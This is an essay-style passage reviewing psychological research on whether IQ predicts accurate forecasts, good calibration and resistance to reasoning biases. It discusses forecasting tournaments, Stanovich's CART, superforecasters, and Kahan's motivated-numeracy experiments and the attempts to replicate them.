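Even 0.42 is high compared with the tournament results, probably partly because the questions were different. Predicting next month's food prices from past figures resembles a number-series item on an IQ test. Judging whether a Syrian no-fly zone is likely requires finding out who wants one, which reports to believe and when to check again. Merkle's forecasters needed to do less of this, so their accuracy depended more on the abilities that the tests measure. People who are good at one kind of forecast aren't necessarily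 as good at the other.

Effort works in the same direction. A tournament lasts for months and is unsupervised, so accuracy in it reflects what Stanovich would call typical performance. Someone with a very high matrix score who forgets to log in for six weeks will do badly. In Merkle's studies, people sat down and completed a survey, much as they would an IQ test.

The second season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition fits this account. Himmelstein and colleagues replaced the volunteers with online workers, who had to make at least five forecasts a session to be paid. Only 11% of the workers had a degree. Their effort was more even than the volunteers', and their ability probably varied more. Their scores on a nine-item number-series test correlated 0.30 with their accuracy, double the correlation among the volunteers on the simplest measure. Correcting for measurement error in both the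 test and the accuracy scores would raise the correlation to about 0.41, though the questions were still about world affairs.

But some people click through surveys without thinking. They do badly on both the tests and the forecasts, which creates a correlation unrelated to ability. Suppose one person in ten is careless and scores two standard deviations lower on both. Even if test scores and accuracy were unrelated among the other nine, the correlation for everyone would be 0.26. Careless answers could therefore explain part of the 0.7.

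The tests distinguished better among weak forecasters than among strong ones. Merkle and colleagues found that most of the 20 scores gave more information about people below the average than above it. Karvetski and colleagues found that written explanations also identified likely poor forecasters more reliably than the very best. This pattern fits Taleb's argument but supports it less than it seems to, because an easy test can't separate two people who both get everything right, even if one is far abler. The tests of matrices, denominator neglect and Bayesian updating still distinguished fairly well between people somewhat above the average.

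A correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 between IQ and forecasting accuracy seems a reasonable guess for the whole population. At that level, the higher scorer of two people would be the better forecaster about two times in three. Among people who have chosen to enter a forecasting tournament, 0.2 to 0.3 seems a better guess.

### Inflation and the length of one's own life

Most people have to guess what prices will do and how long their savings must last. Two studies have compared guesses like these with test scores.

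Finland tests the mental ability of young men during military service. D'Acunto, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *IQ, Expectations, and Choice*, linked those scores to a survey that asks people how much they expect prices to change over the next year. Men with IQs above the median made errors about half as large as other men's. Men below the median more often gave round numbers and implausible ones. Differences in education, income and employment did not explain the gap.

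This is some of the cleanest evidence that high scorers hold truer beliefs. Everyone answered the same question, nobody had volunteered for a contest, and most of the men had taken the IQ test years before. Some of the implausible answers may reflect carelessness, since a man who says 20% may just want to end the phone call. But the answers were also linked to behaviour. Only men who scored above the median were more inclined to spend when they expected higher inflation, which is the right response according to economic theory because money will buy less later.

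Dawson (2025), in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations*, studied 3,946 people in England over the age of 50 who had estimated their chance of living to a certain age. Dawson compared their estimates with official life tables, which give the chance for people of the same age and sex. The errors of people in the bottom 2.5% for IQ (below 70) were more than twice as large as those of people in the top 2.5% (above 130). If errors shrink by a steady proportion as IQ rises, a twofold difference between these groups means that 15 extra points reduce errors by about a seventh.

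The life tables are an imperfect standard. A woman with advanced lung disease who gives herself a 10% chance of reaching 80 may be right, even if the figure in the table is 60%. Dawson accounted for differences in health and lifestyle, which reduces the problem but can't remove it, because people know things about their own bodies and families that surveys don't record.

Dawson's study also tries to show that ability is the cause, by using genetic variants linked to intelligence. Nothing that happens to people after conception changes which variants they carry. If carriers of more of these variants also make smaller errors, a bad job or a long illness can't be the reason that they have the variants. The method depends on three assumptions:

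- The variants really do predict intelligence.
- They don't go together with other advantages, such as richer or better-educated parents.
- They affect people's expectations only by way of intelligence.

Researchers can check the first assumption, and it holds, although the variants predict only a modest part of the differences in IQ. The second is doubtful, because parents who pass on many of the variants may also fill the house with books. The third is the hardest to defend. Variants linked to intelligence are often linked to schooling and health too, and people whose genes make them healthier have a different life expectancy from the one in the table. The genetic evidence makes it more likely that ability improves people's expectations, but it is much weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

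### What makes a forecaster accurate

Nobody can assign people an IQ at random, so any evidence that ability improves accuracy has to be indirect. Mellers and colleagues looked for intermediate steps by fitting a model in which ability could improve accuracy directly or by leading people to update their forecasts more often. About a third of the estimated effect of ability came through updating. Abler people may update more often because they enjoy forecasting more, or because they notice sooner when news affects a forecast. The model can't distinguish these explanations, and it assumes that ability affects updating and that updating affects accuracy.

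Education, rather than intelligence, might explain why people with higher scores forecast more accurately. Among the volunteers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, personal traits and background explained 14% of the differences in accuracy. Education accounted for 44% of that 14%, and intelligence for 21%. Among the paid workers, education made no difference, possibly because so few of them had been to university, and intelligence was the largest factor. Because ability partly determines who gets a degree, these shares are a poor guide to the effect of schooling itself. The Finnish results are more useful, since the gap between high and low scorers remained among men with similar education.

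Training is the only influence on accuracy that researchers have tested in a randomized experiment. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on all four years of the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned some forecasters to a training course. In less than an hour, the course taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, revise forecasts in proportion to new evidence, and watch for common errors such as overconfidence. Trained people's Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than untrained people's, an improvement of 0.02 to 0.03 on the project's average score of 0.30.

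In the first two years, training had a correlation of 0.17 with accuracy. If about half of the forecasters were trained, the trained ones were about a third of a standard deviation more accurate than the others. Among all these forecasters, an advantage that large went with a difference of one and a half standard deviations on the matrix test. An hour of training can hardly have raised anyone's IQ, so Stanovich was right to predict that teaching could make people more accurate without making them more intelligent.

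The size of the effect remains uncertain. Chang and colleagues counted only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year, and training may have influenced who reached that number. The improvement may also depend on the scoring rule, as a later analysis by Schuler and colleagues suggested.

Chang and colleagues found that ability and practice were each associated with better accuracy, largely independently of each other. Mellers and colleagues, however, found signs that ability matters less as people gain experience. Matrix scores, from a test taken before the tournament, correlated 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions to close and only 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues suggest that practice lets less able people catch up, at least within a group that was already well above average. Another possible reason is that after a year and a half the forecasters differed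 more in how closely they still followed the news.

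## Whether high scorers avoid reasoning errors, and whether good judgement is one ability

Forecasts can take months to check, so psychologists more often study judgement with problems like the bat and the ball, which take a minute or two and have answers that follow from logic or probability theory. Many people get these problems wrong in the same way. Correlations between IQ and avoiding such errors range from about zero to about 0.7, depending largely on which problems researchers use and how they present them.

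### The CART

Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak assembled a large collection of these problems in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*. Their test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), has 20 subtests and takes up to three hours. According to detailed notes on the book from the blog Scattered Thoughts, some subtests cover probability and scientific reasoning, including the use of base rates and control groups. Others include a tempting wrong answer or test whether rewording a question changes people's choices. A few test knowledge, such as how common various dangers are, and four cover beliefs such as superstitions and conspiracy theories. The CART also includes questionnaires on thinking dispositions, which don't count towards the total score.

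Each subtest is scored differently. On probability problems, people get credit for an answer of roughly the right size. Overconfidence is a person's average confidence minus the percentage of questions they got right, so someone who is 85% sure on average and right 70% of the time is overconfident by 15 points. For framing, people see the same choice in two wordings at different times and score well if they answer consistently.

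In *Rationality Quotient*, a 2016 interview by Hale, Stanovich said that most subtests correlate between 0.25 and 0.50 with intelligence, and gave these figures:

| Subtest | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning, resisting a tempting answer, financial literacy | About 0.50 or higher |
| Overconfidence | 0.38 |
| Belief in conspiracies | 0.34 |
| Framing | 0.28 |
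| Working out the expected value of a gamble | 0.21 |
| Waiting for a larger sum of money | 0.06 |

The three lowest correlations come from subtests about choices. Someone who takes $50 now over $80 next month may be impatient without holding any false belief. The subtests most directly relevant to true beliefs, such as probabilistic reasoning and overconfidence, have correlations of 0.34 or more.

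### Two readings of one correlation

Stanovich and his colleagues gave the full CART to 350 paid volunteers in a laboratory and 397 online workers. The online workers also took a short ability test of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. The correlation between this kind of ability score and the CART total was 0.695, which means that in about three of every four pairs of people, the person who scored higher on one test would also score higher on the other.

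Ritchie (2017), reviewing the book, thought this figure undermined its main argument, because a short verbal test explained nearly half of the variation in a three-hour test of what IQ tests supposedly miss. He expected a fuller IQ battery to explain more. He also wrote that the two tests shared over two thirds of their variance, but a correlation of 0.695 implies 48%.

Before the review appeared, Stanovich had told Hale that the subtests vary a great deal and that some important ones are only loosely related to intelligence. The correlation for overconfidence is 0.38, which means that about one in five people with an IQ of 130 would be worse than average at judging how much they know. The book also returns to the comparison with dyslexia, which is still a useful concept even though reading comprehension correlates 0.6 to 0.7 with IQ.

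The two sets of figures are compatible. Suppose each of 20 subtests correlates 0.35 with ability and 0.21 with each of the others. Their sum will correlate 0.70 with ability, as in Spearman's argument about adding up many weak indicators. Ritchie is right that an ability test predicts well how many of these errors a person will make in total, and Stanovich is right that it predicts any particular error much less well.

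The correlation of 0.695 may not hold for other tests or other people. The ability test was almost entirely verbal, so a good education would help people with both its antonym questions and the CART's questions about finance and risk. Among 372 students who took a shorter CART without most of the knowledge subtests, the correlation was 0.50. A narrower range of ability among the students could explain the whole drop only if their ability scores were about 40% less spread out than the online workers'.

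Ritchie also complained that the book didn't show whether the CART predicts anything that an IQ test doesn't. Stanovich told Hale that this wasn't the aim, which is fair, but the question remains open. Burgoyne and colleagues describe some evidence from an older test, a set of decision problems used in research from 2007. Scores on it correlated 0.61 with a matrix test, but still predicted bad outcomes in people's lives after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. Measurement error could explain part of this remaining link, as it could for the base-rate tests in forecasting.

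### When each person sees only one version

The claim that clever people are as biased as anyone else comes mainly from one kind of experiment. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many well-known biases were unrelated to ability. These included framing, anchoring (letting an arbitrary number pull one's estimate towards it), outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and the sunk-cost effect (continuing something because one has already paid for it).

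In a later article, Stanovich and West specify that these biases are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of the problem. Suppose a researcher tells half of a group that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation, and tells the other half that 10 of 100 die. If 80% of the first half would have the operation and only 50% of the second half would, the wording has influenced people. But no single answer is wrong, so the researcher can't score anyone individually. The researcher instead compares the gap between the two halves among people with high and low test scores. For many biases, the gap is no smaller among high scorers.

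The likely reason is that nothing in the problem shows that a rule applies. The rule here is that two descriptions of the same facts should lead to the same decision, and a person who has seen only one description has nothing to compare it with. Similarly, someone asked whether more or fewer than 500 babies are born in France each day, and then asked to estimate the number, doesn't know that other people were asked about 20,000. In Stanovich's model, these problems don't prompt people to start reasoning, however much capacity they have.

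Ability does help when people can see the whole problem. Stanovich and West found that it was related to avoiding denominator neglect in problems that show both chances side by side, and to avoiding probability matching. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who always bets on heads wins 70% of the time, while someone who matches the probabilities, betting on heads in 70% of rounds and tails in the rest, wins only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

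Studies disagree about whether the conjunction fallacy is related to ability. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, who sounds like a feminist, and many judge her more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Stanovich and West found this bias unrelated to ability. Burgoyne and colleagues showed each person both statements and found that performance correlated 0.39 with scores on a matrix test. Their volunteers probably also varied more in ability than university students do, so the design may not explain the whole difference between the findings.

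Outside the laboratory, people usually see only one version of a problem. A patient, for example, hears the survival rate or the death rate, but rarely both. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) quotes the remark that "much of life resembles a between-subjects experiment", meaning one in which different people see different versions. If so, the correlations of about 0.50 from the CART overstate how well high scorers avoid these errors in daily life. Scattered Thoughts makes a related criticism, that anyone with the relevant education can tell at once what most CART questions are testing.

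However, a bias that is unrelated to IQ may also be unrelated to other traits. If nobody can see that a rule applies, open-minded and careful people may do no better than others. These experiments are evidence that high scorers are sometimes as wrong as everyone else, but not that some other trait protects people from these biases.

### Noisy measures

Measurement error also lowers the correlations: the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second). Many researchers have given people one problem for each of a dozen or so biases and added up the results. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, collected the reliabilities of such totals. One with 15 problems had a reliability of 0.48, and two with 13 problems had 0.37 and 0.23. If the true correlation with IQ were 0.5 and the IQ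 test had a reliability of 0.9, a researcher would observe a correlation of 0.33 with the most reliable of these totals and 0.23 with the least reliable.

Berthet and de Gardelle reviewed 108 studies and found that when researchers use several problems for the same bias, the reliability is usually above 0.70. The exceptions are framing and sunk costs, where some estimates are below 0.4. But only 14 of the 78 studies that used several problems reported a reliability. The review includes reliabilities for some CART subtests, which can be used to estimate how much measurement error lowered Stanovich's correlations. The last column assumes that the ability test had a reliability of 0.9.

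| CART subtest | Reliability | Observed correlation with intelligence | Correlation without measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Framing | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Waiting for a larger sum of money | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Overconfidence, one of Stanovich's main examples of a failing that intelligence tests miss, may be about as closely related to intelligence as the CART's reasoning subtests are. Patience with money does seem to be separate from intelligence.

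These reliabilities measure how well the answers to different problems agree, so a low figure could mean that the answers vary a lot by chance or that the problems measure different things. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, found signs that the problems measure different things. They wrote two versions of a questionnaire on 13 biases, with every problem in a business setting, and gave them to 1,279 people, mostly students. The answers agreed poorly within each version, and the biases grouped together differently in the two versions. In a second study, with 527 people, they used existing problems, three for each of seven biases, and again the problems for a single bias weren't interchangeable.

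Some scoring rules also fail to distinguish between opposite mistakes. In one problem, people win on a slot machine about one time in ten, and Lori has just won three times in a row. Someone who thinks she is now due to lose commits the gambler's fallacy, and someone who thinks her luck will continue makes the opposite mistake, but both score zero.

### What remains after general ability

Researchers can reduce the effect of measurement error by studying what several tests have in common, since chance errors on one test are unrelated to those on another. Burgoyne and colleagues did this with 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Atlanta, about half of whom had been to college. The participants took ten tests of reasoning, working memory and attention, and four of rationality. Two of the rationality tests concerned base rates, one used problems like Linda's, and one asked people to choose the cards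 that could prove a rule false.

People with higher ability scores did worse on one of the base-rate tests. In one problem, 1% of people have skin cancer and a test is right 99.5% of the time, so a person who tests positive has a 67% chance of having it. Burgoyne and colleagues scored each answer by its distance from the correct one. Someone who guesses 50% is off by 17 points, while someone who follows the test's accuracy and says 99.5% is off by more than 32. That may be why higher scorers did worse, though the researchers suspect that confusing wording was the cause. They left this test out of the main analysis.

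The rationality factor, what the other three tests had in common, correlated 0.54 with general ability, so the two shared about 29% of their variation. A model that treated them as identical fitted the data much worse. The three tests still had something in common after the researchers removed the influence of general ability.

It is less clear that what remained was rationality in general. A single factor with loadings of 0.57, 0.86 and 0.33 reproduces the correlations between the tests (0.49, 0.29 and 0.19) almost exactly, but with only three tests this proves little. The strongest correlation was between the Linda problems and the remaining base-rate test, which both require people to set aside a stereotype in favour of the numbers. The card test requires a different kind of reasoning and had much less in common with the others. It was also so hard that people solved fewer than one in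 ten of its problems on average.

Some of the "errors" are debatable too. In one base-rate problem, nearly everyone in a group lives in a farmhouse, but the man described works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits. Burgoyne and colleagues calculate that a reasonable person could think the description cancels out the base rate, so that the supposedly correct answer is as likely to be wrong as right.

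Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022), in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, ran two studies with a wider set of bias problems. In both, a single rationality factor fit the results best but explained only a modest part of the variation. Numeracy (skill with everyday numbers and probabilities) and actively open-minded thinking were the traits most closely related to this factor. They concluded that the tasks have very little in common beyond these two traits.

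This partly supports Stanovich, since open-mindedness is a disposition and numeracy is partly learned. It is uncertain how much open-mindedness adds. According to Scattered Thoughts, an open-mindedness questionnaire predicted full CART scores better than self-reported SAT scores did. But in a 2008 study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, a measure of thinking dispositions explained only 3% of the variation in rationality beyond what SAT scores explained. University may also teach people both to reason about probability and to approve of changing their minds, which would create a link between the two.

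The ability to resist a tempting answer may depend partly on cognitive capacity. In one of Burgoyne's attention tests, an asterisk flashes on one side of a screen, and people must look to the other side in time to read a letter. Skill at tests like this explained the whole link between working memory and rationality and part of the link between fluid intelligence and rationality. But attention scores correlated so closely with fluid intelligence (0.93 before the researchers dropped one of the tests) that it is hard to tell whether attention or fluid intelligence explains the differences in rationality.

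### Whether good judgement carries over

If good judgement were a single ability, people who judge well on one kind of question would also judge well on others. Forecasting tournaments can test this. Mellers and colleagues sorted the Good Judgment Project's questions by answer format, by region and by how long they stayed open. For each way of sorting, they calculated each person's accuracy in every category and ran a factor analysis. Each time, a single factor accounted for a large part of the variation in accuracy.

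This factor isn't the same as general ability. Scores on the matrix test correlated only 0.23 with accuracy in this group, or about 0.4 after generous corrections. The factor may not be a pure ability, because people who frequently updated their forecasts did so on all kinds of questions. Every question was about world affairs, so skill at forecasting politics could carry over from one continent to another without extending to medicine or money.

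Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* compares experts' forecasts inside and outside their own fields. The correlation between the two was 0.31 for discrimination and 0.39 for calibration. With a correlation of 0.39, the better calibrated of two experts in their own fields would also be the better calibrated outside them about 63% of the time. Specialist knowledge can't explain this, so something more general must carry over. For calibration, it could be the habit of avoiding extreme probabilities. Many people are overconfident, so someone with this habit will be better calibrated on every subject without knowing more about any of them. Caution alone doesn't help a person tell true from false, so the correlation for discrimination is better evidence of a general skill.

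Bias problems may be as strongly related to one another as forecasting questions are. In the set of 15 bias problems with a reliability of 0.48, any two problems would correlate about 0.06 on average, the same as any two forecasting questions in the Good Judgment Project. Forecasting records are consistent because each person answered about 121 questions. If people answered 121 bias problems as weakly related as these, their total scores would have a reliability of about 0.88, the same as the forecasting records. Forecasting may look like one skill and rationality like many partly because researchers have asked people far more forecasting questions.

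### Superforecasters on other tests

In a 2017 study of good judgement, Mellers and colleagues gave two surveys to superforecasters, ordinary forecasters from the same tournaments, and undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. Each survey had about 340 participants. The surveys covered consistency, discrimination, and coherence, but not whether people's beliefs were true.

In the tests of consistency and discrimination, people read statements such as "It is likely that China will seize control of the shoal", and gave the lowest and highest percentages the probability phrase could mean, along with their best estimate. People counted as consistent if their ranges were narrow, and as discriminating if they left a wide gap between "almost impossible" and "almost certain". The coherence problems included the cipher from the Red and Blue teams, choices between medical tests, and probability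 puzzles. In one puzzle, a jar holds 10 chocolate-chip cookies and 30 plain ones, a second jar holds 20 of each, and Fred draws a plain cookie from a jar picked at random. The chance that it came from the first jar is 60%.

| Task | Superforecasters | Ordinary forecasters | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the range for "almost impossible", first survey (points) | 17 | 26 | 30 |
| Chose a useful pair of data logs in the cipher problem | 41% | 36% | 32% |
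| Chose the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Turned down a medical test that couldn't change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Solved the cookie problem | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Solved a base-rate problem about breast cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |

The superforecasters came first or tied for first on every task, and they separated the extreme phrases more widely. The differences on the cipher problem could have been due to chance. Mellers and colleagues combined all the measures in each survey into one score, which correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other. Correcting for measurement error raised the correlations to 0.73 and 0.84, and the researchers suggested that good judgement may be closer to a single ability than psychologists had supposed.

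The corrections are probably too large. They imply that the combined scores had reliabilities of only about 0.4 and 0.5, and they treat all variation the measures didn't share as error. If consistency and coherence are partly separate skills, some of that variation reflected real differences in skill.

Correlations among the three standards of judgement ranged from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaged 0.20. Combining very different groups could produce a figure like that by itself. For example, if two equally large groups differ by one standard deviation on each of two otherwise unrelated measures, the measures will correlate 0.20 in the combined sample.

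The superforecasters also had the advantages of higher fluid intelligence than the average forecaster and experience in elite teams, while the ordinary forecasters in this comparison had worked alone and had no training in probability. Results on the probability puzzles suggest that learning mattered. Superforecasters were more likely to get the puzzles right, but those who got them wrong were mostly as far off as everyone else who got them wrong. This pattern is more likely if more superforecasters knew a rule for solving the puzzles than if they had a better feel for probabilities.

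### Coherence and accuracy

Most bias problems use coherence as their standard, so if people who reason coherently are no more often right about the world, the CART and similar tests reveal little about whose beliefs are true. Mellers and colleagues reported that most studies have found a weak connection between coherence and accuracy, and they suggest this is partly because those studies compared people of similar skill.

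In 2012, Weaver and Stewart measured intelligence, accuracy and coherence in a group of college students. Intelligence had an average correlation of 0.17 with accuracy and 0.28 with coherence. If accuracy and coherence were related only through intelligence, their correlation would be about 0.05 (0.17 × 0.28), so a weak correlation between them is unsurprising in such a group.

Researchers can also measure coherence directly from a person's forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a score that measures the distance between the probabilities someone gives and the nearest set that obeys the axioms of probability. If someone gives a 70% chance to rain and a 70% chance to no rain, the nearest coherent answer is 50% for each, and the distance is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. Giving coherent people more weight improves group forecasts. This is compatible with a weak connection between coherence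 and accuracy, because the weighting only has to reduce the influence of the worst forecasters. People who give impossible probabilities may not be paying attention, which would also make their forecasts bad.

### What a general factor of judgement would have to show

*Overemphasized "g"*, an article on the place of general ability in research on individual differences, says that anyone who wants to separate rationality from intelligence should meet the standards that intelligence researchers apply to their tests. Measures of bias should be reliable and correlate with each other. Many biases can now be measured reliably, but the measures correlate only weakly.

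A general factor of judgement would also have to appear across very different tests. Scores on three sets of multiple-choice questions about probability can correlate because the sets share a format or a rule that some people learned at university. A correlation between overconfidence in a quiz, choice of evidence in the card problem and accuracy in forecasting inflation would be much stronger evidence. The correlation would then have to remain after researchers controlled for general ability, measured by a long battery so that errors in the IQ score weren't mistaken for a separate trait. Finally, the factor would have to predict who is right about new questions. The Forecasting Proficiency Test's results on base rates and Bayesian reasoning came closest to this, but those are two particular skills.

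Such a factor would overlap a good deal with general ability. Burgoyne's correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the rationality factor unexplained by ability. Correcting the CART's correlation of 0.695 for measurement error, assuming both tests have a reliability of 0.9, would raise it to about 0.77 and leave about 40% unexplained. The studies so far suggest that numeracy and open-mindedness account for some of this remainder, and that much of the rest is specific to particular errors. An IQ test is therefore a useful guide to how a person will do over many different problems, but direct tests are better for finding out whether that person is overconfident or neglects base rates.

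## Whether high scorers hold truer beliefs on contested questions

People often care about the answers to contested questions, such as whether gun laws save lives, whether immigrants commit more crimes and whether two glasses of wine a night will harm them. An unwelcome answer could embarrass their party or mean giving up something they enjoy. Few volunteers in the forecasting tournaments can have cared whether Moody's downgraded Greece, and nobody has a stake in the price of the ball. Myside bias, the tendency to judge or produce evidence in favour of what one already believes, is Baron's main worry about how people think. If able people resist it better, their advantage should be greatest on contested questions. If they use their ability to argue for their own side, their beliefs might even be less accurate than other people's.

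### Myside bias and ability

In the 1980s David Perkins asked people for arguments about public issues. More intelligent people came up with more arguments in total, but intelligence had much less to do with how many they found against their own opinion. The psychologist Paul Klaczynski later gave people descriptions of flawed experiments that either supported or contradicted their views. People with better verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both kinds, but they were harsher on the experiments that contradicted their views, to the same degree as everyone else.

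Stanovich's group found the same thing with several other methods. In one experiment, students read that a year at university cost $12,000, of which students paid about $3,500 and taxpayers the rest. They then wrote arguments for and against making students pay the full cost. Most wrote more arguments for their own side, and the size of the imbalance was unrelated to their ability. In another experiment, smokers were less likely than other people to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and people who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely than John Kerry's voters to think that invading Iraq had made America safer. The researchers found biases like these on 15 issues, and none of the biases was smaller among the more able students.

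In a third experiment, some American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the US government was considering a ban. Others read that Germany was considering a ban on the Ford Explorer for the same reason. About 78% of the first group thought the US should ban the German car, but only 51% of the second group thought Germany should ban the American one. Students above the median in ability favored the American car as much as those below it.

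Stanovich and West describe myside bias as "virtually independent of intelligence" in university samples. Students' IQs vary less than those of the general population, which lowers correlations, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. If ability correlated 0.3 with avoiding the bias in the general population, and students' IQs had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 15, the correlation among students would still be about 0.2. Stanovich's group found several correlations of zero.

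High scorers do reason better when they are told to set their beliefs aside. For example, they are better at seeing that if all things that are smoked are good for the health, and cigarettes are smoked, then it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. But people rarely get such an instruction outside a courtroom.

People who are equally biased can still differ in accuracy. Suppose two people estimate what share of a country's prisoners are immigrants, and both lean 10 percentage points in the direction that suits their politics. The more able one knows more, so her other errors are typically about 10 points, compared with 20 for the other person. Her typical total error is then √(10² + 10²) = 14 points, and his is √(10² + 20²) = 22. If both lean by 30 points instead, their total errors are 32 and 36. She is still more accurate, but the bias they share now causes most of each person's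 error.

### The bias blind spot

Most people think they are less prone to bias than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich compared the size of people's blind spots with their scores on measures of ability and reflective thinking. People with higher scores had somewhat larger blind spots. Their extra confidence wasn't justified, because in this study neither ability nor the size of the blind spot had much to do with how many biases people showed.

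A *New Yorker* article about the research, "Why smart people are stupid", gave many readers the impression that clever people are more biased in general. But a comment in *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, points out that West and his colleagues stated twice that most biases are less common among people of higher ability, and presented the blind spot as an exception. A high scorer who claims to make fewer reasoning errors than average is therefore often right, though the claim would be much harder to defend for myside bias.

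### The skin cream and the gun ban

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that ability can worsen public disagreement about issues such as climate change and gun control. He thinks people interpret evidence in ways that keep them in agreement with the groups they belong to. People often blame the disagreement on poor understanding of science instead, but if that were the cause, those who understand science best should disagree least. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose that person friends and even work. So it can be sensible for each individual to side with the group, although everyone suffers if the group is wrong. Able people have the same reason to do this as anyone else, and they are better at finding arguments for the group's view.

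Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested the two explanations on 1,111 American adults. Each person answered nine questions that measured numeracy and read about one made-up study. In one version, researchers had tried a new skin cream on some patients and not on others:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
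| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

75% of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the cream seems to do harm. But as in the earlier example of treated and untreated patients, many people go by the largest number and conclude that it works. A second group saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that patients who used the cream had the higher recovery rate. Two more groups read that the numbers were counts of cities, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, where crime had fallen or risen a year later. The ban reduced crime in one version and increased it in the other.

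Overall, 59% of the answers were wrong, which is worse than guessing. On the skin cream question, more numerate people did better whatever their politics, and 75% of the top tenth for numeracy answered correctly. On the gun ban question, only 57% of the top tenth did.

The researchers then estimated how much more likely people were to read the table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The answer that suited liberal Democrats was that the ban reduced crime, and the answer that suited conservative Republicans was that it increased crime. Among people who had answered three of the numeracy questions correctly, the difference was 25 percentage points. Among those who had answered seven correctly, it was 45 points.

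Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people checked the figures only when their first impression was unwelcome. A numerate liberal who glanced at the table and thought the ban had increased crime would look again and find the mistake. If the first glance suggested that the ban worked, the same person would stop there. Less numerate people often missed the right answer even when they wanted to find it.

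The evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. The difference between the two gaps is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) did report a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, in which people with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more inclined to accept evidence that suited their politics. Conservatives were no more prone to this than liberals.

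Even if Kahan is right, the problem affects only a small share of what people believe. He and his colleagues point out that Americans don't split by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether governments should run fire services. On such questions, the researchers expect people who understand science better to hold better-informed views.

### Attempts to repeat the result

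Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted ten earlier studies that tested whether numeracy increases the effect of politics on reasoning. One study, in Australia, found that it did, six did not, and three had mixed results. One of the three was a 2021 replication by Persson and colleagues with 3,000 people, which found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the effect.

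The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, published a guest post on its blog that questioned whether one of the first of these failures was a convincing replication. Kahan also argued that a fair test needed a large sample of typical Americans, while many of the failures came from small groups who were easy to recruit.

Stagnaro and colleagues used the numbers from Kahan's table with a panel of 2,355 Americans, which one of the researchers on Kahan's study agreed was representative enough. They divided the participants among five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics.

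On gun control, the topic Kahan studied, the pattern was reversed. People below the median for numeracy were 19 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics, while people above it were only 2 points more likely. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that numerate people are more partisan.

The format of the data may matter more than the reader's politics. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave Kahan's problem to 1,000 online workers and showed some of them the numbers as coloured sections of two equally long lines. Of those who saw the lines, 56% answered correctly, compared with 43% of those who saw the table. The lines helped about equally on the skin cream and gun ban versions of the problem. Numeracy again did not increase the effect of political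 identity.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* also provides some evidence against Kahan's claim. In its experiment, people judged two fictitious studies about the climate, and more numerate people treated the two more even-handedly. The data were too weak to show whether numeracy changed how far people leaned towards their existing opinion.

The best reading of this research is that people favour their own side on political questions, and that higher ability doesn't reliably increase this bias but does help people interpret evidence correctly, even when they dislike it.

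### Prior beliefs

Some of what looks like party loyalty may be a reasonable use of what people already believe. Suppose Hanna thinks there is a 90% chance that gun bans reduce crime, and Ivan thinks there is a 10% chance. Both read a new study which concludes that a ban increased crime. Before seeing the result, both thought there was a 70% chance that the study was sound. A sound study always finds the truth, and an unsound one is equally likely to come out either way.

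By the rules of probability, Hanna should now think there is a 32% chance that the study is sound:

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.32

Ivan should put the chance at 81%. If the study had found that the ban reduced crime, the two would have swapped opinions of it. To an observer, they would look like partisans who each praise the studies they like, though neither has made a mistake.

Their beliefs about the ban also change reasonably. Hanna's confidence that bans reduce crime should fall from 90% to 61%, and Ivan's from 10% to 2%. Both move towards the study's conclusion, which would not happen if either ignored unwelcome evidence.

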